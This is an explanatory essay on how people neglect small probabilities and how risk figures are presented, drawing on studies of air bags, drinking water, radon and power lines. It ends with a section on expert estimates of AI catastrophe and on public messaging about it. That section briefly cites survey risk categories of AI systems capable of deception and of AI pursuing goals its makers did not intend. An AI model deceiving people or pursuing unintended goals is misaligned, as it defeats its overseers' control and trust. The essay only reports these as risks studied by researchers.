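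Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* gives another example. A shopper is choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so going there carries a slightly higher chance of crashing into an envoy's car, wrecking peace talks and setting off a nuclear war. That harm is so vast that it could outweigh the prices and the distance in a calculation of expected harm. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore the risk.

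Philosophers call a risk *de minimis* if it is permissible to ignore it. Most accounts use a probability cut-off, but Smith asks how abnormal the event would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need given the evidence. In his theory, people may choose either by ordinary expected value or by expected value with the very abnormal possibilities left out.

Smith's test doesn't excuse the students who bid nothing for insurance against drawing the one red chip from a bag of 100, because drawing it needs no special explanation. It also doesn't excuse homeowners who ignore a hundred-year flood on a known floodplain, because such a flood is ordinary bad luck. But a dam collapse just after the dam passed a thorough inspection would need explaining, so people living below it might be entitled to ignore the possibility.

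Two other philosophers, Lundgren and Stefánsson, object that someone who ignores a possibility might choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Smith suggests preventing this by using ordinary expected value to break ties. Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that people could ignore dangers they can easily remove, such as early Lyme disease, an infection that may not yet cause symptoms. Smith replies that evidence such as a tick bite would make the disease less abnormal, so people might have to consider it. Without such evidence, he thinks someone booking a holiday can ignore it. The two sides disagree most deeply about extreme harms, which Lundgren and Stefánsson think nobody should ignore. Smith thinks the trip to the shops shows that people can sometimes ignore them.

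Ignoring tiny risks is easier to defend for an individual than for a government. One American who ignores a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly risk of death gives up very little, but a regulator who ignores it for 330 million people accepts about 330 deaths a year.

### Paying nearly the same at 1% and 99%

The responses in the electric shock experiment are the hardest to defend. The median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Neither chance is small enough to ignore, and the case for using minimax when probabilities are unknown doesn't apply, because the experimenters stated both probabilities.

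Distrust of the stated figures would have to be extreme to explain the payments. To produce these payments by blending the stated chance with a prior belief of 50%, people would have had to give the stated chance a weight of only about 18%. Participants who faced a fine responded strongly to the same two chances, so they evidently believed them.

The fear a severe outcome causes may be a better reason to give severity extra weight. Someone who would worry all day about a 1% chance of a shock may sensibly pay several dollars to stop worrying, even if that much worry is unreasonable given the odds, just as a traveller may avoid flying to escape the anxiety. But a government should not necessarily spend heavily on removing the hazard if it could relieve the fear for less.

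## Ways of presenting small probabilities

When a government tries to calm an exaggerated fear or raise concern about a neglected danger, the way it presents the probability can change how worried people are overall (k in the response rule) or how much they respond to differences in probability (a). Only an increase in a reduces probability neglect. A chart that halves concern about a tiny risk might also halve concern about a serious one, so researchers have to test each format on people who face different probabilities.

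### Dots and scales for car safety

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, compared three visual aids for presenting small risks. They mailed one of the aids to most of their American respondents, then interviewed them all by phone about buying a side-impact air bag. They told some respondents that the air bag would cut the yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others that it would cut the risk from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000. The second reduction is twice as large, so anyone who judged by expected harm would pay about twice as much for it.

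One group received a linear scale, another a logarithmic scale, a third a sheet of 25,000 dots, and a fourth no picture. Both scales marked other dangers, such as dying in a fire (1.5 in 100,000 a year) and dying from a lightning strike (2 in 10 million).

The Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999) contains preliminary results from 1,104 interviews. The medians below come from putting the fitted figures into the researchers' model.

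| Visual aid | Median payment for the smaller cut | Median payment for the larger cut | Ratio | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $233 | $256 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Linear scale | $279 | $383 | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| Logarithmic scale | $207 | $342 | 1.65 | 0.72 |
| Dots | $159 | $306 | 1.92 | 0.94 |

People paid almost the same for both cuts with no picture. With the dots, they paid less for the smaller cut and more for the larger one than they did with no picture, so the dots did not simply make people more or less alarmed. The published paper reports that payments varied with the size of the cut with each of the three aids, but were close to proportional to it only with the logarithmic scale and the dots.

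The ranking of the aids in the table is uncertain because each value of a has a margin of error of almost ±0.6. These preliminary results therefore can't establish that dots work better than a logarithmic scale, and even the difference between dots and no picture is only borderline significant.

The dots may help because people can count them. On a sheet of 25,000 dots, a risk of 2.5 in 10,000 is about six dots and 1.5 in 10,000 is about four. The method would be hard to extend to rarer disasters, since showing a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 as a single dot would take 400 sheets.

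Words seem to help less than pictures. In an earlier survey, Hammitt and Graham told some respondents that a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000 is like 105 minutes in a year, but their payments were no more sensitive to the size of the risk than those of respondents who saw only the numbers. Krupnick and his co-authors report in the same proceedings that 32% of the respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. They found that surveys can largely avoid this problem by always using the same denominator, as in 5 in 100,000 and 10 in 100,000.

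### A magnified ladder for drinking water

The air bag study covered only a twofold difference in risk. Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, covered a range of more than 200-fold, at probabilities closer to those of rare disasters. They interviewed 237 people at home in Herrin, Illinois, a town of about 10,000, about trihalomethanes. These chemicals form when a town chlorinates its water, and they slightly raise the risk of cancer. Respondents said how much more they would pay on their yearly water bill for a filter.

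Carson and Mitchell first tried a logarithmic risk ladder, but many people in their focus groups found it hard to understand. The final version was a linear ladder from 0 to 1,000 deaths a year per 100,000 people, with two successive enlargements of its bottom end. Interviewers also expressed each risk as a number of cigarettes smoked. Cutting the risk by 2.43 in 100,000 was equivalent to smoking 11 cigarettes in a lifetime instead of 65.

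The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group that valued three small cuts in risk or a group that valued three larger ones.

| Group | Yearly deaths prevented per 100,000 people | Share offering nothing | Mean yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cuts | 0.04 | 87% | $3.78 |
| Smaller cuts | 0.43 | 66% | $11.37 |
| Smaller cuts | 1.33 | 42% | $23.73 |
| Larger cuts | 2.43 | 58% | $15.23 |
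| Larger cuts | 4.43 | 39% | $26.25 |
| Larger cuts | 8.93 | 20% | $44.27 |

People clearly noticed the differences. Carson and Mitchell fitted curves with values of a between 0.36 and 0.63, depending on how they treated extreme answers and the order of the options.

Yet people offered more to prevent 1.33 deaths, the largest cut their group saw, than another group offered to prevent 2.43, the smallest cut it saw. Carson and Mitchell think respondents overstated what they would pay for the largest cut in the hope of getting it. Respondents may also have judged each cut mainly against the other two. In the group with larger cuts, a is about 0.8, but comparing the matching cuts across the two groups gives only about 0.35.

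Much of the response came from people deciding whether to pay at all. The share who offered something rose from 13% for the smallest cut to 80% for the largest. Among those people, the average offer rose from about $29 to $55, which gives an a of only about 0.12. This resembles the chip experiment, in which some students dismissed a 1% risk and the rest overpaid to insure against it. A good ladder may help people decide which risks are worth considering but do much less to change how they value those risks.

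Everyone in Herrin saw the ladder, so we can't tell from the survey how people would have answered without it. In *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions*, Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues (2001) also found that people said they would pay more for larger risk reductions, in surveys in Canada and the United States. The 930 people in the Canadian survey went through audio and visual explanations on a computer and were tested on their grasp of probability before being asked what they would pay.

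### Outrage and comparisons with normal levels

In these surveys, respondents considered risk reductions calmly and nobody was to blame. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, uses "outrage" to mean the part of people's reaction to a risk that depends on things like whether they trust the authorities and have a say in decisions.

Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave 156 New Jersey residents one of two news stories about leaking barrels of chemical waste. In one, a state official answered questions and handed out a list of the chemicals. In the other, he refused to name them and told angry residents that they probably wouldn't understand. In both, he denied that there was any serious danger. Readers rated the risk at 2.65 out of 6 after the first story and 4.96 after the second.

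The researchers regarded the technical information in the two stories as identical, but a reader who learns that an official won't name the chemicals may reasonably suspect that they are dangerous. A further experiment is stronger evidence that readers neglected the facts. The researchers made a solvent spill about 100,000 times more serious by changing how toxic the solvent was and how many people it reached, and this had very little effect on how risky readers thought the spill was.

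The radon and nuclear waste experiment that Sunstein cites tested whether better explanations would help. In it, 1,402 homeowners in North and South Carolina read a news story about radiation in a group of houses and imagined receiving a test result for their own. In one story, radon gave them a 4% lifetime risk of lung cancer. In another, builders had illegally used sand contaminated by nuclear waste, and the risk was 1 in 100,000. The third story had the same risk as the second, but the radiation came from natural uranium in the sand and nobody was at fault.

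Some homeowners received only a risk figure, the number of people in a given population who would get lung cancer. Others were told only that their radiation was 20 times the normal outdoor level (radon) or 200 times below it (nuclear waste). A third group received the risk figure and a chart showing a risk ladder, other causes of death, the official level for taking action, and a red arrow marking their own result. The table gives the average perceived threat on a scale from 4 to 23.

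| Information | Radon (4%) | Nuclear waste (1 in 100,000) | Natural uranium (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk figure only | 13.9 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| Comparison with normal level | 16.5 | 10.9 | not tested |
| Risk figure and chart | 15.8 | 10.5 | 7.6 |

People shown only the number felt little more threatened by radon than by nuclear waste, and were equally willing to act against both, though the radon was 4,000 times as likely to give them cancer. A chart and a comparison with normal levels each widened the gap in perceived threat from 1.3 points to more than 5.

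The scores don't support Sunstein's claim that, even after these explanations, outrage had nearly the same effect as a 2,000-fold increase in risk. The effect of outrage, measured as the gap between nuclear waste and natural uranium, was 2.8 points with or without the chart. The chart increased the effect of the risk itself, widening the gap between radon and natural uranium, a 4,000-fold difference in risk, from 4.1 points to 8.1.

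The effect of outrage therefore fell from about two thirds of the effect of a 4,000-fold difference in risk to about a third. Its effect on willingness to act fell from practically all of that difference's effect to about half. The 2,000-fold figure probably comes from halving 4,000, but a 2,000-fold difference does not have half the effect of a 4,000-fold one. If each tenfold rise in risk adds the same number of points, half the effect corresponds to only about a 63-fold difference, because 63 × 63 is about 4,000.

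Both explanations came from an independent university expert whom readers mostly trusted, even when they distrusted the state official. The same chart might have been much less effective coming from the official.

The chart also separated a large risk from a tiny one, which is easier than separating two tiny ones. Its ladder was linear, and the nuclear waste result sat almost at zero. A result ten times lower would have been in almost the same place, so the chart could hardly have helped people tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000,000. A comparison with normal levels has a different weakness. It gives no information about harm, since a normal level may already be dangerous or may be so harmless that 20 times as much would not matter.

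The designer of a risk ladder can also raise or lower concern about the same risk by choosing where the ladder ends, because this changes how high up the risk appears. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994), in *High Risk or Low*, asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine a given level of radon or asbestos in their homes, and varied where that level appeared on the ladder. Moving it from one quarter to three quarters of the way up had about the same effect on perceived threat as doubling the actual risk.

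### Longer periods

Another approach is to restate a small probability over a longer time. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used this approach in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978) to explain why few American motorists then wore seat belts. They estimated that 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Each safe trip also rewards a driver for not wearing a belt.

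An American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. If every trip carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one fatal accident is

1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 1.1%

This is about 1 in 88. The same calculation gives a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

Slovic and colleagues showed 79 people, mostly students, the risks of car travel either per trip or over a lifetime. Of those who saw the risks per trip, 10% expected the information to change their seat belt use. Of those who saw the lifetime risks, 39% expected to use seat belts more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

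However, the per-trip figures came with a statement that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime figures came with a statement that they were important, so either the period or the advice could have caused the difference. The researchers did not check whether the participants later wore their seat belts, and they doubted that the new attitude would last through thousands more safe trips.

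Sunstein reports that 90% of people told the risk per trip said they would not wear seat belts. If that figure comes from this experiment, it is a misreading, because the 90% said only that the information would not change what they did, and some of them already wore seat belts.

A longer period raises every probability by about the same factor. If one car has a fatal accident on 1 trip in 3.5 million and another on 1 trip in 7 million, their lifetime risks are about 1 in 88 and 1 in 175, so the second car is still half as dangerous. Restating the risk over a lifetime can therefore increase alarm without helping people compare the cars, unless they find the lifetime figures easier to judge.

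The probability of the rarest disasters, such as a dam collapse, is too small to be familiar even when stated over a lifetime, so people may still dismiss the risk.

### Repeated reports of rare losses

Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, found that regular summaries of accidents, crimes or disease can make people less careful. Authorities often publish such summaries and may expect them to make people more careful.

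Players chose buttons on a screen with two areas of 130 buttons each. A button in the safe area cost 2 pence, with a 1 in 200 chance of costing 8 instead. A button in the risky area cost 1 penny, with a 1 in 200 chance of costing 200. The average loss per button was about 2 pence in both areas, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout. In the first experiment, 89 students played 200 rounds. Every other round, some saw a summary of what all 130 buttons in each area had just cost, some saw the result of one random button from each area, and some saw neither.

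Participants who saw the full summary chose the risky area 34% more often than those who saw no extra results, and participants who saw one random button chose the risky area 39% more often. In a second game, in which buttons in the risky area cost 3 pence half the time, extra results made no significant difference. The effect therefore seems to depend on the loss being rare.

A full summary gives accurate information about the rare loss, but it mostly shows how rarely the loss happens. With a 1 in 200 chance per button, about half of the summaries would contain no large loss, and most of the others would contain just one among 130 results. Yechiam and colleagues conclude that people judge by what usually happens, and the risky area was usually cheaper. Players took slightly less risk after a summary with at least one large loss, but the drop was only marginally significant. Two or more large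 losses had no more effect than one, so the summaries did not make players more sensitive to how common the losses were.

Two more experiments, with 93 and 70 students, produced smaller increases of 22% and 16% with the full summary. The overall differences between groups were only marginally significant in each. In the third experiment, the rare loss was 300, which made the risky area about 25% worse on average, but players who saw summaries still tended to choose it more.

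These players lost only small sums and were in no danger. Yechiam and colleagues point to a possible real-world example in northern California, where homeowners' estimates of earthquake risk fell after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake as information about earthquakes spread. The usual explanation is that people had overestimated the risk, in which case the information corrected a mistake.

Regular reports on rarer disasters would contain even less bad news. If a government published a yearly safety record for 1,000 dams, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing in any year, 99 out of 100 reports would list no collapses.

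## Messages about worst cases, with advanced AI as a current example

Dot displays and risk ladders help people judge how small a probability is. Officials can also talk about the disaster itself, either to frighten people into taking precautions or to reassure them that it almost certainly won't happen. Sunstein expects frightening people to work and reassuring them to fail, because people who picture a disaster stop thinking about its odds. If he is right, reassurance could even do harm, since people have to picture the disaster to learn that it is unlikely.

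### Reassurance that raises concern

The main evidence for this comes from research on power lines. Power lines and household appliances produce weak electric and magnetic fields, and Soviet studies in the late 1960s led some people to suspect that the fields harm health. By the early 1980s scientists had many negative results and no definitive evidence of significant harm.

In a pilot study from that period, reported in *Power-Line Frequency Electric and Magnetic Fields*, Morgan, Slovic and colleagues asked 116 Carnegie Mellon graduates to rate sixteen possible hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors. The graduates, who did not yet know that the researchers were interested only in electric and magnetic fields, thought the fields fairly harmless. They ranked electric blankets least risky in 48% of their rankings and large power lines least risky in 19%.

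The researchers then gave them a non-technical account of the fields and their possible effects on health. On seven-point scales, dread of the fields rose by an average of 1.20 points for power lines and 0.92 for electric blankets. People also became surer that the fields were a real risk, by 0.72 points for power lines and 0.58 for electric blankets. Dread also rose in the group whose version of the account left out cancer and birth defects.

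Some of this was sensible learning. The largest shift, 1.36 points, was towards the view that scientists did not understand power-line fields well, which was true and was in the material the graduates had just read. Most of them still wanted no more than modest regulation. The study also had no group that rated the fields twice without reading anything. Before the second ratings, everyone had answered questions about regulating the fields, their possible effects on cells and how much it would be worth paying to halve people's exposure. Those questions may have done as much as the information to make the fields seem dangerous.

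In *Perception of Risks From Electromagnetic Fields*, MacGregor, Slovic and Morgan (1994) tested a finished brochure about the fields by surveying 60 Oregon residents in 1990 and another 139 in 1993. They compared people's ratings before and after reading it, and found that particular passages had strongly influenced beliefs about what the fields could do.

MacGregor (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Community Relations*, describes the 16-page brochure, which covered research on brain cancer, birth defects, chronic depression and other disorders. Its writers stated when there was no evidence of an effect, as with depression, but readers still became much more alert to the whole range of illnesses. Many seemed to imagine the fields interfering with the body's natural electrical activity, as a light dimmer interferes with a radio. That idea can explain almost any illness, so telling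 readers that scientists had found no link to depression did little to convince them there was none. Readers may also have assumed that scientists would look for a link only if they had some reason to suspect one.

Sunstein cites this study as evidence that concern rises even when people hear mostly "apparently trustworthy assurances" that the risk is tiny. But the brochure's writers gave no such assurance; they wrote that nobody could yet draw firm conclusions about the fields and health. The study is therefore better evidence that concern rises when people are told the science is unresolved than that it rises when they are reassured.

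Sunstein's other source, Alhakami and Slovic's *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (1994), supports his point only indirectly. It mainly concerns the tendency of people who think a technology is very beneficial to think it less risky, which it links to their overall evaluation of the technology. If people judge risk partly by how much they like a technology, a long discussion of its dangers may make them like it less, and so think it riskier, however reassuring the details are.

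Real disputes offer examples too, though without comparison groups. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an abandoned chemical dump, the local health department publicised studies that found little evidence of harm. Sunstein quotes an activist's account in which a mother looked at the sheet of numbers, started crying and asked whether she was going to die. But her three children were already ill, so she had more reason than most to doubt the figures.

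### Conflicting risk figures

People often hear conflicting estimates of a risk. Viscusi (1997) gave some people a low estimate from government and a high one from industry, and gave others the reverse. Sunstein reports that both groups treated the high estimate as more informative. Viscusi called this an "irrational asymmetry".

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, found the same tendency in a survey about cancer risks from pollution. It was stronger when the experts disagreed and weaker among smokers.

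People lean towards the high figure partly because of arithmetic. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a dam collapse at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. A listener who trusts them equally should average the two, which gives about 1 in 2,000. That is half the higher figure but fifty times the lower one, so a fair listener will seem to have sided with the pessimist. The bias Viscusi describes goes beyond this effect, because he compared people's answers with a model that already allows for the averaging.

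*Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information* (Cameron, 2002) offers some evidence against a general tendency to overreact. In the study, 608 college students saw local temperature records and gave their best, high and low guesses for the average temperature in the 2010s. They then saw forecasts attributed to government scientists and to environmental groups, and guessed again. The students did not combine the figures as probability theory prescribes, but on average they were not "alarmist learners" either.

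That phrase has a narrower meaning in Cameron's study. She counted people as alarmist if they gave outside forecasts more than full weight, singly or together, so their own view moved further than the forecasts justified. Viscusi's subjects leaned towards the higher of two figures, which someone can do without giving the two more than full weight in total. A forecast of warmer weather is also much less frightening than a cancer risk, so the two results can both be right.

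Sunstein concludes that giving people a wide range of reassuring and alarming accounts may not help. This advice is awkward for officials, because leaving out the high estimate would mislead people when experts disagree.

### Showing the worst case

Sunstein advises officials who want people to take a neglected danger seriously to show vivid images of the worst that could happen and say little about probability. He points out that some of the most effective campaigns against smoking have used vivid images of illness and death. He repeated the advice after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* in The New Republic. There he blamed people's failure to prepare on optimism, memories of false alarms and a wish not to think about disaster, and suggested reminding people of times when things did go wrong.

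Sunstein is much less confident about how officials can calm people. He thinks stressing the low probability is unlikely to work, and he knew of no strategy with good evidence behind it, apart from the charts and comparisons that Sandman and colleagues had tested. His best suggestion is to change the subject and let time pass. Officials can also stress the value of the activity, as President Bush did when he presented flying as patriotic after the attacks of September 2001. That fits Alhakami and Slovic's finding, since people who think better of flying may also come to see it as less risky. But changing the subject depends on journalists doing the same. Sunstein counted 940 references to shark attacks in a news database for the month to 4 September 2001, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased.

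The arsenic experiments give Sunstein's first piece of advice some support, because the gruesome wording mattered most at the smaller risk and may have stopped people from dismissing it. But such messages don't help people tell which risks deserve concern. A frightening film about dam collapses would probably alarm viewers about as much over a sound dam as over a cracked one, because they respond to the flood and hardly at all to its probability. Viewers therefore have to rely on the filmmakers to have judged the danger correctly.

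Critics might call worst-case messages manipulation, because officials who use them exploit a weakness in people's reasoning instead of helping them overcome it. Sunstein takes the objection seriously, because governments ought to treat citizens with respect. He replies that such messages are acceptable in principle if the government is democratically accountable and the risk is genuinely serious. Tobacco companies and others who profit from risky behaviour use similar methods, and he thinks governments should probably be free to respond in kind. Citizens are likely to rebel if officials go too far.

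The last part of this reply is weak. Citizens can notice that officials have exaggerated a danger only if they know how likely it is and care about its likelihood, and the technique works because many don't. Sunstein's condition that the risk be serious also leaves officials to decide which risks qualify, and he argues in the same essay that governments often neglect probability too. His reply is strongest for smoking, where the probability of harm is high and well established, and much weaker for rare or disputed dangers.

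The obvious alternative is to state the likelihood, the size of the harm and the uncertainty together. Until the mid-1980s, American environmental rules required something similar, in that federal agencies had to describe the worst case for certain projects and indicate how probable it was. In one dispute, over a development plan in Okanogan County, Washington, the worst case was devastation of the local mule deer herd. The Reagan administration replaced the rule with one that excludes purely conjectural harms, and the Supreme Court upheld the change. Sunstein thinks that environmental groups wanted worst-case analysis partly because it would attract public attention, and that the government dropped it because it expected people to overreact. Both sides apparently expected the public to respond more to the description of the disaster than to its stated probability.

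The chart in the radon study gives some reason to be more hopeful about full information, at least where the difference in risk is large. The research on power lines suggests that explaining how a harm would come about would also help. Readers who wrongly think of the body as a radio need that picture corrected before any statistic will make sense to them. MacGregor also notes that risk analysts offer the public probabilities when people typically want to know whether they are safe, so a message might need to include the level of risk that calls for action.

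Giving people full information has two drawbacks. Some will still round a stated 1 in 100,000 down to zero, when a vivid description might have made them consider the risk. Others will focus on the high end of the stated uncertainty range. Officials could describe the disaster concretely, then give comparisons that show how likely it is. Like any chart, such a message would need testing on people who face different probabilities.

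### How likely experts think an AI catastrophe is

Advanced AI is a difficult case for all of this advice because officials need to know whether the danger is large before they choose between a warning and reassurance. Nearly everyone agrees that the probability of disaster is low for the dams and chemical works in earlier examples, but experts disagree about whether it is low for AI.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method over three rounds, so the experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030.

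If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within those five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and cyberattack. The estimate for competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems, was 16.6%. Even with pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

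These figures do not give the overall chance of a catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. But the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe fell into several categories, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure.

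"Catastrophic" also covers very different events. An event qualifies if it meets any of several thresholds, including more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to institutions. A large hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, which would make 1 million deaths about a hundred times as bad as the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that different experts may have had different ones in mind.

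The researchers ranked the risks by the panel's average severity scores, which builds magnitude neglect into the method even if every expert is fully sensitive to numbers. Scores ran from 1 to 5, and the fourth level, "severe", covered everything from about 100 deaths to 1 million. On this scale, a danger certain to kill 1,000 people scores 4, while a danger with an even chance of killing 1 million people or nobody averages 3, although its expected deaths are 500 times higher. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied at 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe differed by about five percentage points.

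Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert beliefs, which nobody has checked against real frequencies. They also warn that small changes to the thresholds could have moved some risks above or below 10%. The panelists work on AI and its risks, and people who think AI is dangerous may be more likely to choose such work. These limitations don't show that the estimates are too high, but the estimates lack the support that years of accident records give to figures for road deaths.

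Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament that produced a much lower estimate, roughly a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. This figure and the 21.5% describe different events over different periods, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that the experts disagree. To make them comparable, the table spreads the 3% evenly over 75 years, which is a crude assumption, and counts only the smallest number of deaths that would qualify.

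| Event | Chance over five years | Deaths | Expected deaths over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, if it means 1 million deaths | 21.5% | 1 million | 215,000 |
| Human extinction | about 0.2% | 8 billion | 16 million |

On these figures, extinction is about a hundred times less likely than the other event but has about 75 times as many expected deaths. A reader who responds weakly to numbers of deaths will find the first row more alarming. One who pictures the end of humanity may find the second row worse without looking at either probability, and neither reader will have compared expected harm.

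### Warning the public about AI

Some critics of worst-case messages about AI have a different worry from Sunstein's. They fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

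Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms with or without these headlines. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a survey respondent can express great concern about both, but a legislature has limited time and may have to choose which to deal with first.

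The experiments varied the topic of the headlines. They were not designed to vary the probability of a catastrophe and the number of deaths separately, so they can't show whether people concerned about extinction would be less concerned if they thought it a hundred times less likely.

Large companies seldom tell the public about worst cases from AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the 100 largest, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics or the concentration of power, three risks that an expert panel had ranked among the five most severe. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that an AI system might pursue goals its makers did not intend.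 The sample omits several leading AI developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Companies may also manage risks that they don't discuss in public.

Sunstein's advice on calming people doesn't transfer well to AI. Changing the subject makes sense only when the danger is in fact tiny, and the panel's estimates are far from tiny. Telling people that a catastrophe is improbable would present one side of an unresolved dispute as settled. It might also backfire if the power-line findings apply here, although those studies did not test this. When a developer tests whether its AI could help someone make a biological weapon and reports that it could not, the developer also tells readers that an AI might one day do so.

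His advice on raising alarm has the opposite problem. A vivid account of an AI catastrophe could persuade people who had dismissed the danger to consider it, which may be worthwhile if the panel is even roughly right. But the account would be about equally persuasive whether the true chance were 20% or 0.02%, so it would give the public no more reason than before to support costly precautions over cheap ones. That choice depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much each precaution would reduce the chance.

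Surveys that ask only how worried people are about AI can't show whether they are reacting to the likelihood of a catastrophe or to its severity. Researchers could test this more clearly by telling different groups that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%, and that it would kill 1 million people or everyone, then asking what they would pay to prevent it. They would also need to ask for each person's own estimate of the chance, because experts disagree publicly and participants have good reason to doubt any stated figure. If people believed the figures and cared only about expected harm, the hundredfold rise in probability would multiply their payments by a hundred. If payments instead rose in proportion to probability raised to the power a, with a at 0.1, similar to the result for electric shocks, they would increase by about 60%.
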